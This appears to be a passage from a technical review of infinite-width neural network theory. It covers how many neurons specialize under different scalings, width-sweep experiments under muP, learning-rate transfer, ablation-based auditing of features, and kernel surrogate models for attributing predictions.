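Specialization barely changes the feature kernel as a whole, since ten neurons in 10,000 contribute only about a thousandth of it. But the unchanged neurons' contribution along the target is only about a millionth of the kernel, so the ten specialized neurons increase that part roughly a thousandfold. Someone comparing the kernel's entries before and after training could mistake this change for noise.

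This heuristic argument considers only patterns that someone has thought to propose, and it leaves out constant factors, so an estimate of ten could really be three or thirty. The scaling with width is easier to test. Rubin and colleagues trained 300 networks at each of several widths, with 40 input dimensions and 1,600 examples, and counted the neurons whose overlap with $w_*$ exceeded three standard deviations of the untrained distribution. The count grew linearly with $\sqrt{N/d}$. In networks as wide as their input, the number of examples needed to start learning grew in proportion to $d$, which also agrees with $\sqrt{Nd}$, since $N = d$.

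An auditor should use a threshold stricter than three standard deviations, because about 27 neurons in a Gaussian layer of 10,000 would pass that threshold in one direction or the other by chance. The specialized neurons are at about ten standard deviations when $d=100$, so a threshold of five would separate them cleanly.

### The count under other scalings and nonlinearities

Under mean-field scaling the outgoing weights are smaller, which multiplies the second term by $N$. The sum becomes $Md+N^2/M$, and its minimum is at

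$$M=\frac{N}{\sqrt d}.$$

The same layer would then have about 1,000 specialized neurons instead of 10. Their share, $1/\sqrt d$, does not depend on the width, so a distribution over neurons can include them even at infinite width. Under the $1/\sqrt N$ prefactor, the share is $1/\sqrt{Nd}$, which shrinks to zero as the layer widens. The published counts test only the $1/\sqrt N$ case, and Rubin and colleagues warn that overfitting can make their bound uninformative under mean-field scaling.

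The nonlinearity also matters, because a neuron that levels off gains little from larger weights, while a ReLU neuron's output keeps growing. One ReLU neuron with overlap $\mu$ gives $E=\mu^2d+N/\mu^2$, the same expression with $\mu^2$ in place of $M$. We therefore can't tell from the scaling argument whether to expect ten neurons of size 1 or one neuron of size $(N/d)^{1/4}\approx3.2$. In experiments on a noisy two-bit parity, Rubin and colleagues found the second arrangement. A few neurons grew, and their size increased with width as predicted. This case is harder for an auditor, because widening the layer makes the important neurons larger without adding others that could replace them.

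### Widening one layer can move the feature to another

A network with two hidden layers, of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$, can specialize in either layer when trained on the same cubic target. In one pattern, the first layer stays unchanged and $\sqrt{N_2/d}$ second-layer neurons specialize on $w_*$, giving $E\approx\sqrt{N_2d}$, which does not depend on $N_1$. In the other, a few first-layer neurons specialize on $w_*$ and every second-layer neuron shifts slightly towards or away from the cubic target, giving $E\approx(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$. Rubin and colleagues call this second-layer shift magnetization.

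Let $d=100$ and $N_2=10{,}000$, and ignore constants. The second-layer pattern has $E=1{,}000$. With 100 neurons in the first layer, the other pattern has a lower $E$, about 460, so it occurs, and about five first-layer neurons specialize. With 10,000 neurons in the first layer, the other pattern has a higher $E$, about 2,150, so the second-layer pattern occurs instead. About ten second-layer neurons then specialize, and no first-layer neurons do.

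This switch appeared in ensembles of 300 small networks with $d=N_2=10$. As the first layer widened, its number of specialized neurons at first grew roughly as the cube root of the width. Past a certain width, second-layer neurons represented the linear feature instead, and the first layer approached its untrained distribution. A list of important neurons from a narrow model may therefore point to the wrong layer of a wider one, even when both learn the same function.

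### Nine neurons out of 512

Göring and colleagues trained a layer of 512 ReLU neurons with Langevin dynamics on a sparse parity task, where the target is the parity of 4 out of 35 bits. Once the dataset was large enough for learning to begin, nine neurons correlated strongly with the target. In those nine, the weights on the four relevant bits grew far larger than those on the other 31. Most of the layer stayed close to its initial state.

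Göring and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop they call input feature selection. All neurons are trained on the same remaining error, but a neuron that happens to be better aligned with the relevant bits receives a larger update, which aligns it further. This also shrinks the remaining error, so less aligned neurons receive a weaker signal and weight decay pulls them back towards zero.

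Their plain mean-field theory treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, which allows outliers. If each neuron had a 9 in 512 chance of specializing, a layer would contain about nine specialized neurons, give or take three. But the distribution that solves the theory's equations has only weak tails, and the neurons all shift towards the relevant bits in the same modest way. The theory therefore predicts the onset of learning much better than the later fall in error.

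The extended theory gives each input coordinate its own penalty on large weights and lets the solution set that penalty, a technique from Bayesian statistics called automatic relevance determination. If $\rho_j$ multiplies the penalty on coordinate $j$, then in a wide layer

$$\rho_j\approx\frac{1}{\langle w_j^2\rangle},$$

where the brackets average over neurons. Initially $\langle w_j^2\rangle$ is about $1/35$ and $\rho_j$ is about 35. If the mean square of the weights on a relevant bit grows tenfold, the penalty factor drops to 3.5, which lets those weights grow further. Irrelevant bits keep a strong penalty. This feedback restores the heavy tail, and the theory then closely matches the trained networks' test error across dataset sizes and noise levels.

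Göring and colleagues also prove that, once the relevant bits have a slight lead, the noise variance at which learning begins no longer depends on the input dimension. In the plain theory the threshold is lower by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, or about 6 for 35 bits.

The repair relies on a new penalty that is not part of the real training procedure and that suits tasks in which individual input coordinates differ in relevance. The neurons are also still independent in the theory. An auditor could use the theory to predict which inputs matter and how heavy the tail should be, but would have to inspect the trained weights to find the nine neurons.

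### An outlier neuron and an outlier direction

Göring and colleagues show that the start of learning also appears as an outlying eigenvalue of the feature kernel, meaning that one pattern across inputs becomes much stronger than the rest. Such an outlier need not come from a few neurons. Write the trained weight matrix, with one row per neuron, as

$$W=W_0+u\,w_*^\top,$$

where $W_0$ is random and $u_i$ is the amount of $w_*$ that training has added to neuron $i$. For 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs, compare two cases. In one, a single neuron has $u_i=10$ and the others have zero. In the other, every neuron has $u_i=\pm0.1$. The length of $u$ is 10 in both.

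The singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along its principal directions, have exactly the same distribution whether one large neuron carries the direction or many neurons share it, because rotating the neurons among themselves leaves the statistics of $W_0$ unchanged. In both cases, one singular value is about 14 and the rest lie below about 11. An auditor has to look at how the direction is divided among neurons to tell the cases apart. The effective number of neurons, calculated from each neuron's share of the total squared overlap with $w_*$, is about 4 for the single large neuron and about 4,000 for the shared direction.

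A population theory can describe the shared direction because that direction is a slight change in every neuron's distribution. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, from May 2026, uses such a theory to track outlying directions in weight matrices. In the magnetized second layer, for example, each neuron's shift is tiny, but together the shifts represent the target. The single large neuron differs because replacing it with a fresh sample from the population would remove most of what training added along $w_*$.

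Specialized neurons can also be hard to detect from a spectrum. By a standard result about random matrices, an added direction separates from the bulk only if the length of $u$ exceeds $(N/d)^{1/4}$, which is 3.16 here. Ten specialized neurons with $u_i=1$ give a length of $\sqrt{10}$, which is exactly at this threshold. The same is true at any width and input dimension if the number of specialized neurons is $\sqrt{N/d}$. But they are easier to detect from their weight norms. An ordinary neuron in this layer has a squared norm of $1\pm0.14$, while a specialized one has about 2. Sorting neurons by norm would therefore find the ten even if the auditor did not know $w_*$, though it would not reveal a direction shared by all 10,000.

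### How long specialization takes

In other settings, much of the layer specializes, but only after a delay. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies a network of $k$ neurons that learns to imitate a teacher network of the same size, where $k$ grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$. The outgoing weights are fixed, and each gradient step uses a new example.

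The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. During this stage each overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron stays near $1/\sqrt d$, and a Gaussian description with a few collective quantities predicts the loss accurately. The loss then plateaus until a positive fraction of the student's neurons specialize, meaning they align with individual teacher neurons. Zhou and colleagues found no similarly compact description of what follows the plateau. *Statistical physics of deep learning* found the same sequence at equilibrium as the amount of data grows.

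On the plateau, the student's weight matrix $W$ and the teacher's matrix $W^0$ already satisfy

$$W^\top W=W^{0\top}W^0$$

to a good approximation. The equation still holds after every student neuron has found its own teacher neuron. An auditor who tracked only this matrix, or the singular values of $W$, would see almost no change while the neurons went from mixtures of many teacher features to one feature each.

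To estimate the delay, Zhou and colleagues follow the largest overlap $\omega$ of a student neuron. With learning rate $\eta$ it grows as

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}\propto\frac{\eta}{kd}\,\omega^{r-1},$$

where $r$ is the lowest degree above two in the nonlinearity's Hermite expansion: 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. The largest of $k$ random overlaps starts at about $\sqrt{(\log k)/k}$, so the time to reach a sizeable value is of order

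$$\frac{k^{1+r/2}}{\eta\,(\log k)^{(r-2)/2}}.$$

If width and input dimension both double, learning the linear part takes twice as many steps and the quadratic part four times as many. Ignoring the logarithm, specialization takes 5.7 times as many with tanh and 8 times as many with ReLU. Measured times followed this formula in networks of up to 560 neurons at a fixed learning rate. If someone doubled both dimensions of such a ReLU network but only quadrupled the number of training steps, training could end on the plateau. The layer would then look like a smooth population because its neurons had not had time to differentiate.

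ReLU networks also specialize imperfectly. Beyond the linear term, the Hermite expansion of ReLU has only even terms, so a student neuron can align with a teacher neuron or point in the opposite direction. Since $\phi(-u)=\phi(u)-u$, the output of a reversed neuron differs from the teacher neuron's only by a linear term. With fixed outgoing weights, these networks can remain stuck with some neurons aligned and others reversed. The tanh networks eventually aligned correctly.

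### Specialists for different inputs

Specialized neurons can even make up most of a layer's active neurons when different inputs need different features. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) drew inputs from separate clusters, each with its own centre, predictive direction and target function. They trained networks of 4,096 hidden neurons without cluster labels. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lay almost entirely in the plane of one cluster's centre and predictive direction. This definition is broader because it does not require the rest of the layer to stay generic.

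They also called a neuron active if it belonged to the smallest set that accounted for 99.9 percent of the layer's total importance. The results for 25 clusters are below. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two weighted sums, as in many modern architectures.

| Nonlinearity | Active neurons | Specialized share of active neurons | Specialized neurons per cluster, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 24 |
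| GELU | 431 | 78% | 13 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 7 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 6 |

When the directions of the weights were randomized, practically no neuron passed the test. The share of specialized neurons ranged from 16 to 95 percent across all the tasks. But the last column matters more for an audit of one prediction, and its values are small. Specialized neurons also were not always active mainly on their own cluster. In this task, only 46 percent of the GELU specialists drew more than half of their activity from their cluster, compared with 96 percent for ReGLU.

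For a simplified version with cubic targets, unlimited data and very small initial weights, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that ReLU neurons specialize. The network's output is almost zero early in training, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron moves towards the nearest peak in its correlation with the target, and every peak belongs to a single cluster. For almost every random start, each neuron ends up aligned with one cluster, which is equally likely to be any of them and independent of where the other neurons end up. With 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to cover them all with 99 percent probability.

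This agrees with Vaintrob's picture, in which neurons are independent given their roles. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each cluster would get about 164, give or take 13, and a population theory would describe the layer well. Specialization is a problem for such a theory only when too few neurons share a role.

### What ablation finds in each case

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a layer of 10,000 neurons carries one feature. The table shows the expected results if the neurons carrying the feature contribute equally. In the last column, the auditor keeps each neuron with probability one half and doubles the outgoing weights of those that remain. These results are calculations from the neuron counts, not measurements.

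| Case | Neurons carrying the feature | Chance that 100 random ablations include one | Part of the feature lost with one of them | Typical error after random halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large ReLU neuron | 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Specialization, prefactor $1/\sqrt N$ | 10 | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| Specialization, mean-field scaling | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Direction shared by all neurons | 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |

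With ten specialized neurons, an auditor would have to ablate about 2,600 random neurons to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. Sorting the neurons by weight norm first would require far fewer ablations. If the neurons share a direction instead, ablating single neurons doesn't help, whichever ones the auditor picks, and the auditor has to remove the direction from the weights of the whole layer.

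Squared error makes the effect of ablating a single neuron look even smaller. If ten neurons supply the whole target in equal parts, removing one takes away 10 percent of the output but creates an error of only 1 percent of the target's variance. Removing all ten creates an error of 100 percent, while the ten separate errors add up to only 10 percent. When n neurons share a feature equally, the sum understates their joint effect by a factor of n, so an auditor needs to ablate suspected groups together.

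For clustered data, the measured effect of an ablation depends as much on the test inputs as on which neurons are removed. Removing all the specialists for one of 25 equally common clusters mainly damages one input in 25, so averaging over all inputs dilutes the effect 25-fold, and a test set without that cluster might show almost no effect. Abedsoltan and colleagues instead removed the inactive neurons, refitted the outgoing weights of the active ones, and largely recovered the full network's performance. In the SwiGLU network of the table, that means removing 94 percent of the layer. Ablating a single neuron chosen at random from that layer would therefore usually have almost no effect, even though predictions for a given cluster could depend on about six neurons.

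## The same network trained at many widths

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network on photographs or text, so researchers test the feature-learning limit by training one architecture at several widths and checking whether its behaviour stops changing as it widens. In this width sweep, they keep the depth, data, batch order and parametrization fixed. If a measurement levels off, they use its value in the widest network to approximate its value at infinite width.

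### Why agreement between widths is not proof

A measurement can appear to settle without having a limit. Suppose it rises by 1/8 when the width doubles from 128 to 256, by 1/9 at the next doubling, and so on. By a width of 4,096 the steps have shrunk to 1/12, but the measurement still grows without bound because the sum 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 + … is infinite.

Even when an infinite-width limit exists, comparing narrow networks with the widest one understates their distance from the limit, because the widest network still has a gap of its own. If a systematic gap falls as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the width, a network of width 4,000 has half the gap of a network of width 1,000. The measured distance between the two is then only half of the narrower network's distance from the limit.

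A sweep over widths can also stop too early. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks under muP on a target that depends on a few directions of the input. The best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of about 8,192, which a sweep ending at 4,096 would have missed. The earlier rate was clearly suboptimal for wider networks.

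### Where the widths agreed

Later work builds on the width sweep by Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They used muP and trained mostly on fresh data so that memorization would not affect the comparison. They call a property consistent if, beyond some width, its values very probably stay within a small interval.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Width at which behaviour was nearly consistent |
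|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18, a convolutional network | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (about a million photographs) | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with images heavily altered each time | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer with 4 layers | One pass | About 4,000 |

Networks this wide are used in practice; GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288. The harder tasks needed wider networks. When GPT-2-style models of different widths were trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, their loss curves agreed early in training but separated later, and the curves of the wider models stayed together for longer.

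The agreement extended beyond average loss to individual predictions. Vyas and colleagues tracked the score, or logit, that each network gave to the correct answer on particular held-out images and masked words. As the networks widened, these scores became consistent, and their root-mean-square distance from the widest network's scores over a test set shrank. This is direct evidence about individual predictions, but not about rare ones. For the transformer, the distance was averaged over only 100 test points.

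The researchers also compared internal representations. In the ResNets, the feature kernels of wide networks converged. The distribution of preactivations (the weighted sums that neurons compute before applying the nonlinearity) became clearly non-Gaussian during training but had nearly the same shape at every large width. In the transformers, the preactivations stayed close to Gaussian, though their mean and variance changed. The attention matrices, which record how much each position in the text draws on every other, also converged.

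These results support the population picture for kernels and typical neurons. They are much weaker evidence about exceptional neurons, because a few specialized neurons hardly alter a histogram or a kernel. The transformer sweep also held the number of heads fixed and lengthened the keys. According to a later calculation by Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, all heads in a layer become identical as the keys become infinitely long. Agreement between attention matrices in this sweep is therefore weak evidence about whether a head in an ordinary model has a special role.

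With a large learning rate and small batches, the loss jumps up and down from step to step, and early in training even these individual jumps matched across wide muP networks. The sharpness of the loss surface, its largest curvature in any direction, also followed a similar course across widths. Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width networks could therefore help to explain other phenomena, including outliers and induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text), though they tested neither.

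### Why an ensemble of narrow networks falls short

The researchers trained networks of the same width from several random seeds and averaged their outputs to separate finite-width variance from finite-width bias. Small ensembles were enough, and on ImageNet, averaging three networks gave most of the benefit.

At large widths, neither averaging nor further widening made much difference. At narrow widths, averaging helped, but the bias was much larger than the variance, so a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones. The bias was also larger on harder tasks.

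Vyas and colleagues trace this bias to the average tangent kernel. In their simplest test, a lazy network with three layers learned a quadratic function, so its kernel stayed fixed. Averaged over seeds, its loss is approximately

$$L(t)=\sum_k c_k\, e^{-2\lambda_k t},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue of the average kernel and $c_k$ is the part of the target that lies along the corresponding eigenfunction. The eigenvalues hardly changed with width. However, narrow networks had more of the target along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn.

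For example, suppose a fast mode has eigenvalue 1 and a slow mode has eigenvalue 0.1, and that 5 percent of the target lies along the slow mode in a wide network and 10 percent in a narrow one. At time 0.5 the losses are 0.39 and 0.42, which would look almost the same on a plot. By time 5 both networks have learned the fast mode and the losses are 0.018 and 0.037, so the narrow network's loss is twice as large. The narrow networks in an ensemble share this disadvantage on average, and averaging their outputs does not move the target back to the fast mode.

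The final kernels of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern. Their eigenvalues agreed closely across widths, but the target was better aligned with the fast modes in wider networks. This supports the idea that the explanation also applies outside the lazy setting, although the calculation treats the final kernel as if it had been fixed throughout training. Strong feature learning can reduce the effect.

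The same account explains why narrower networks diverge from the common loss curve earlier. The effect of a kernel error of order $1/N$ on the output accumulates at every step. To leading order, the accumulated error depends on $t/N$, so halving the width halves the time before the error reaches a given size. The width needed for an accurate infinite-width description therefore grows with training time.

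This leading-order estimate did not hold late in training. After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, Vyas and colleagues fitted the training loss with

$$L(N)=D+C\,N^{-\beta}.$$

The fits were excellent, which is evidence that the loss approaches a limit $D$. But the exponent depended on the task and differed substantially from the value of 1 that the calculated corrections predict. An auditor who extrapolated from one width with a $1/N$ correction could therefore misjudge how far a fully trained network is from the limit.

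### Repeated data

Most of these results come from networks that rarely saw an example twice. When the researchers trained repeatedly on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the losses on those images did not converge with width, even in the widest networks they could train. Both bias and variance remained on the training images, but approached zero on test images as width increased.

A simple calculation suggests how both results can be true. Suppose the training loss falls as $e^{-Rt}$, with $R=1$ in one network and 1.1 in a wider one. At time 10, the losses are 0.000045 and 0.000017, a ratio of 2.7 that keeps growing. If the test loss also includes 0.3 from images on which both networks do poorly, the same difference hardly changes the total. Vyas and colleagues compared the losses on a logarithmic scale, where differences between very small training losses are easy to see.

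Networks of two different widths can agree on new images while their losses on training images differ by a large factor. This difference matters if an auditor wants to know how confidently a network has memorized a training record.

Agreement between widths on the test set also depended on the data. With 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, networks of different widths differed clearly on the test set too, and some ensembles of narrower networks did better than ensembles of wider ones. A different convolutional network, trained on ImageNet without data augmentation, behaved consistently across widths at first, but the loss curves diverged sharply after about five passes through the data. An infinite-width account that works early in training may therefore fail for the same network once it begins to overfit.

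### Comparison with the kernel limit

Earlier experiments comparing finite networks with the fixed-kernel limit had mixed results. Lee and Xiao's group found close agreement in a setup designed to be near that limit, while Chizat and colleagues found that linearizing ordinary image classifiers made them much less accurate. Vyas and colleagues also cite several papers from 2020 to 2022 in which the kernel limit described realistic deep networks poorly.

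Like Atanasov and colleagues, they widened a convolutional network under the muP and NTK rules, starting from a width where the two rules agree. The muP networks soon became consistent across widths, while the NTK networks learned more slowly as they widened and their kernels aligned less with the labels. The NTK networks would reach their limit only at much larger widths, because feature learning has to fade first. The consistency at practical widths is therefore evidence for the feature-learning limit, not for infinite-width theory in general.

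Many practitioners use neither rule exactly. They use the standard parametrization with one learning rate for all the weights, which they retune at each size. Existing theory predicted that wide networks trained this way would either become unstable or stop learning features. Haas (2025), in *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks*, found that the best learning rates shrink much more slowly with width than this theory implies, because cross-entropy loss lets hidden layers keep learning stably even as the outputs grow without bound. Once the theory accounted for this, its infinite-width predictions held at moderate widths. A limit derived for a different loss function than the one used in training can therefore be qualitatively wrong about how a network learned.

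### Learning rates that carry over

Developers of large models rely on another kind of agreement between widths when they tune the learning rate on a small model and use it, unchanged or rescaled by a known rule, on a large one. This is called hyperparameter transfer, and it often works well under muP. Its success may not be evidence that the small and large models are both close to the same limit.

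*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer as the best learning rate converging to a positive constant as width grows, and proves that this happens in deep linear networks. But the best learning rate can converge long before the network does. Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer language models with the optimizer Adam at widths up to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width. The gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit fell as $N^{-0.52}$, where $N$ is the width, so the gap was about four times as large for the narrowest model as for the widest.

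To find out why, they divided each step's reduction in loss among directions in the weight matrices. The 60 leading directions in each matrix accounted for most of the reduction, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions accounted for the extra improvement in wider models but barely affected which learning rate was best. Successful transfer of the learning rate is therefore evidence that the dominant part of training has converged with width, but the rest of the network's behaviour could still depend on width.

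Ghosh and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by how much a two-layer network of width 128 relied on the weaker directions to learn them. The best learning rate was stable across widths for the quarter of images with the least reliance, but it fell as width increased for the 5 percent with the most. Networks of different widths also agreed less about which images belonged to this difficult 5 percent. If an auditor studies a narrow model in place of a wide one, the match will probably be worst on such inputs.

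Transfer can also fail for whole training methods or tasks:

- **Muon.** This optimizer makes each weight update spread over many directions. With Muon, the learning rate tuned at width 128 became suboptimal in wide language models, and only about 10 leading directions per matrix gave a contribution that was stable across widths.
- **Sharpness-aware minimization.** This method perturbs the weights before each update in order to find flatter solutions. Haas proved that, under ordinary muP with a single perturbation size, only the last layer receives an effective perturbation at large width. Transfer worked after he scaled the perturbation separately for each layer.
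- **A target that needs many neurons.** When two-layer networks learned whether a point lies inside a ball, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best learning rate converged so slowly that tuning a small network saved no computation.

Even when a learning rate transfers across widths, the infinite-width limit may not be the cause. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) examines this in LLaMA-style language models. muP assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. In a layer 16 times as wide, the same relative weight change would then have four times the effect, so muP makes relative changes four times smaller.

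The measured advantage soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, muP's smaller changes would make the wider network's representations move four times more slowly. Transfer still worked with a common form of weight decay whose strength does not shrink with the learning rate. Over time, this weight decay makes relative weight changes the same at every width, which cancels the muP adjustment. Transfer was poor when weight decay did shrink with the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues reproduced most of muP's benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training. They attribute the assumption's failure to batches that are large relative to the width, whereas the infinite-width derivation holds the batch size fixed as the width grows.

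These results make learning-rate transfer weak evidence that the infinite-width limit describes language models late in training. Developers can find the right learning rate for a large model even if muP theory doesn't accurately describe how that model learns.

### When data grow with the model

Vyas and colleagues kept training time fixed as they increased width, and they caution that their conclusions do not cover limits where both grow. In practice both grow, because developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation increase training tokens roughly in proportion to parameters. At fixed depth, doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples its parameters and therefore its training tokens. The number of tokens per neuron roughly doubles, so as models get larger, they move away from the regime where width is much greater than the amount of data.

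Simon and colleagues point out that an infinite network with a fixed dataset can fit that dataset perfectly. It therefore cannot explain why larger models reach lower losses when model size is the limiting factor. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* also objects to using the very wide limit when data are plentiful. Both papers point to joint limits such as the proportional regime, but the solvable versions mostly describe linear or very shallow networks.

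Results on growing training times are similarly restricted. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network with one trainable matrix. They compare the loss caused by using a narrow network's best learning rate in an infinite one with the difference between the two networks' best losses. For $T$ training steps, the ratio is of order

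$$\frac{T}{\sqrt N}.$$

Transfer is therefore efficient if the number of steps grows more slowly than the square root of the width. In the transformer example, with a fixed batch size, the number of steps grows as the square of the width, far outside the proven range. Transfer may still work there. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds useful transfer across widths in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. But the best peak learning rate still has to fall as the cube root of the training time, so training eight times as long requires halving it.

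The very wide limit predicts that training adds a few outlying singular values to a weight matrix and leaves the rest of its spectrum unchanged. On CIFAR-10, *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* found this pattern in ResNets and saw similar behaviour at widths of 256 and 2,048. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and more clearly in language models trained on 4 billion tokens, the whole spectrum changed shape. The paper proposes that the difference comes from the number of outputs. A language model with a width of 768 may have to choose among 50,000 tokens, so it has to learn far more directions than a theory with a few outliers allows. The limit's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that it describes the weights of a language model.

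### Circuits and ablation

No published width sweep of language models appears to measure circuits (the sets of components that carry out a particular task) or the effects of ablating them. The nearest studies compare models that differ in more than width.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits in the Pythia family of language models, which differ in depth as well as width. When the researchers replaced activity outside a core shared by several circuits with its average value, the core retained an accuracy of 28 to 32 percent in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, but at most 0.5 percent in models with 410 million or more. A small core may be less sufficient in larger models, but other results in the study changed with the ablation method. With activity set to zero, the larger models kept 35 to 90 percent accuracy when whole components were ablated, and at most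 0.5 percent when individual connections were ablated.

Architecture can affect a network's circuits more than size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three types of circuit in six language models. In models whose attention heads share keys and values in groups, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and targeted ablation broke them cleanly. Models of comparable size with separate keys and values for every head had diffuse circuits that resisted targeted ablation. Someone comparing a small model with a large one from another family could easily mistake this difference for an effect of width. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) varies the size of one kind of network and counts the circuits that explain it, but the networks are small and learn logic gates.

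A controlled sweep over widths could distinguish between the possibilities that the calculations on specialization leave open. Suppose researchers quadruple a layer's width and measure, before and after, how much a chosen feature changes when they remove the neuron that affects it most. If a fixed share of the layer's neurons carry the feature equally, that change should fall to a quarter of its original size. If the number of specialized neurons grows as the square root of the width, it should fall to half. If one neuron carries the feature at every width, it should not fall, even when the loss, the kernels and the typical predictions have converged.

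## Kernel models fitted to trained networks as explanations

An auditor with a single trained network can't run a width sweep, but can compute a tangent kernel from the network's weights and fit a kernel model to its training data. This method uses the mathematics of the fixed-kernel limit without assuming that the network is near that limit, so the auditor has to measure whether the kernel model is faithful.

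### Two kernels with one name

Theorists can calculate the infinite-width NTK before training and without the labels. The empirical NTK is also an inner product of gradients, but it is computed from an actual network's weights, so after training it can contain features the network learned from the labels.

A very wide linear network with one hidden layer shows the difference. Its inputs are the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, its target is the first coordinate $x_1$, and its output is $\frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)$. Up to a constant factor, its tangent kernel is

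$$\Theta(x,x')=\langle a^2\rangle\; x\cdot x'+\big\langle (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')\big\rangle,$$

where the brackets average over neurons. Before training, every weight has a mean square of 1, and the kernel is $2\,x\cdot x'$. With $\gamma=\sqrt8$, fitting the target triples the mean squares of $a$ and of the first component of $w$ but leaves the second component unchanged. The kernel becomes $6x_1x_1'+4x_2x_2'$.

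| Pair of inputs | Targets | Kernel before training | Kernel after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | Same | 0 | 2 |
| $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ | Opposite | 0 | −2 |

If the target had been $x_2$, the values in the last column would be swapped, while the infinite-width NTK would still give 0 for both pairs. A model that uses the trained kernel therefore takes the learned features as given. It may help an auditor understand how the network uses those features, but not why the network learned them.

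### How far and how fast the kernel moves

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) investigated when the kernel acquires these features by training image classifiers normally for a while and then switching to linearized training, which freezes the kernel. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data and then at a constant speed. It outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of 3 within three or four passes. Switching after 15 to 45 percent of the training time was enough to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

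Even a kernel taken from a partly trained network improves less with additional data than a network does. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) compared networks with infinite-width kernels and with empirical kernels taken at several stages of training, and the networks' errors fell faster as the dataset grew. Suppose a network and a kernel model both have a 10 percent error with 1,000 examples, and their errors fall as $n^{-0.3}$ and $n^{-0.2}$ respectively. With a million examples, the network's error would be 1.3 percent and the kernel model's 2.5 percent. Agreement at one dataset size is therefore weak evidence that a kernel model learns from data in the same way as a network.

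Researchers have also used fixed-kernel theory to choose optimizers and to set error bars. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested three such uses:

- **Optimization.** A theorem guarantees fast convergence for natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the geometry of the model, if the gradients stay nearly constant around the initial weights. None of the tested networks met this condition, not even a two-layer network with ten million neurons and 16 training examples. The guarantee therefore didn't apply, though this doesn't prove that the optimizer would be slow.
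- **Uncertainty.** In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward, so it has to balance trying uncertain actions against repeating good ones. A formula from NTK theory put so much weight on uncertainty that the program explored almost all the time, and it often did no better than random choice. Making the network ten times wider had no visible effect.
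- **Forgetting.** If wide networks train lazily, they should lose less of an earlier task when they learn a new one. Shallow networks behaved this way. Wide residual networks trained to high accuracy did not, and their weights still moved substantially.

The uncertainty test went better when Wenger and colleagues kept the empirical kernel but learned the scale of the error bars from data instead of taking it from theory. The program then performed almost as well as with the best setting found by search, so the trained kernel was useful with this change. These experiments concern the fixed-kernel limit and do not test muP.

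### Building a surrogate and attributing a prediction

By the chain rule, a network's final output is its initial output plus a contribution from every training example at every step, each weighted by the kernel at that step. A kernel surrogate replaces this history with one kernel from the end of training and new coefficients. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, built such surrogates for classifiers with what they call the trace NTK,

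$$\kappa(x,x')=\frac{\sum_c g_c(x)\cdot g_c(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert},$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of the network's score for class $c$ and $g(x)$ stacks these gradients for all classes. The denominator gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself. The surrogate's score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ci}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+b_c ,$$

and Engel and colleagues fit $W$ and $b$ to the same labels as the network. The attribution to training example $i$ is $W_{ci}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+b_c/n$, so the attributions add up to the score.

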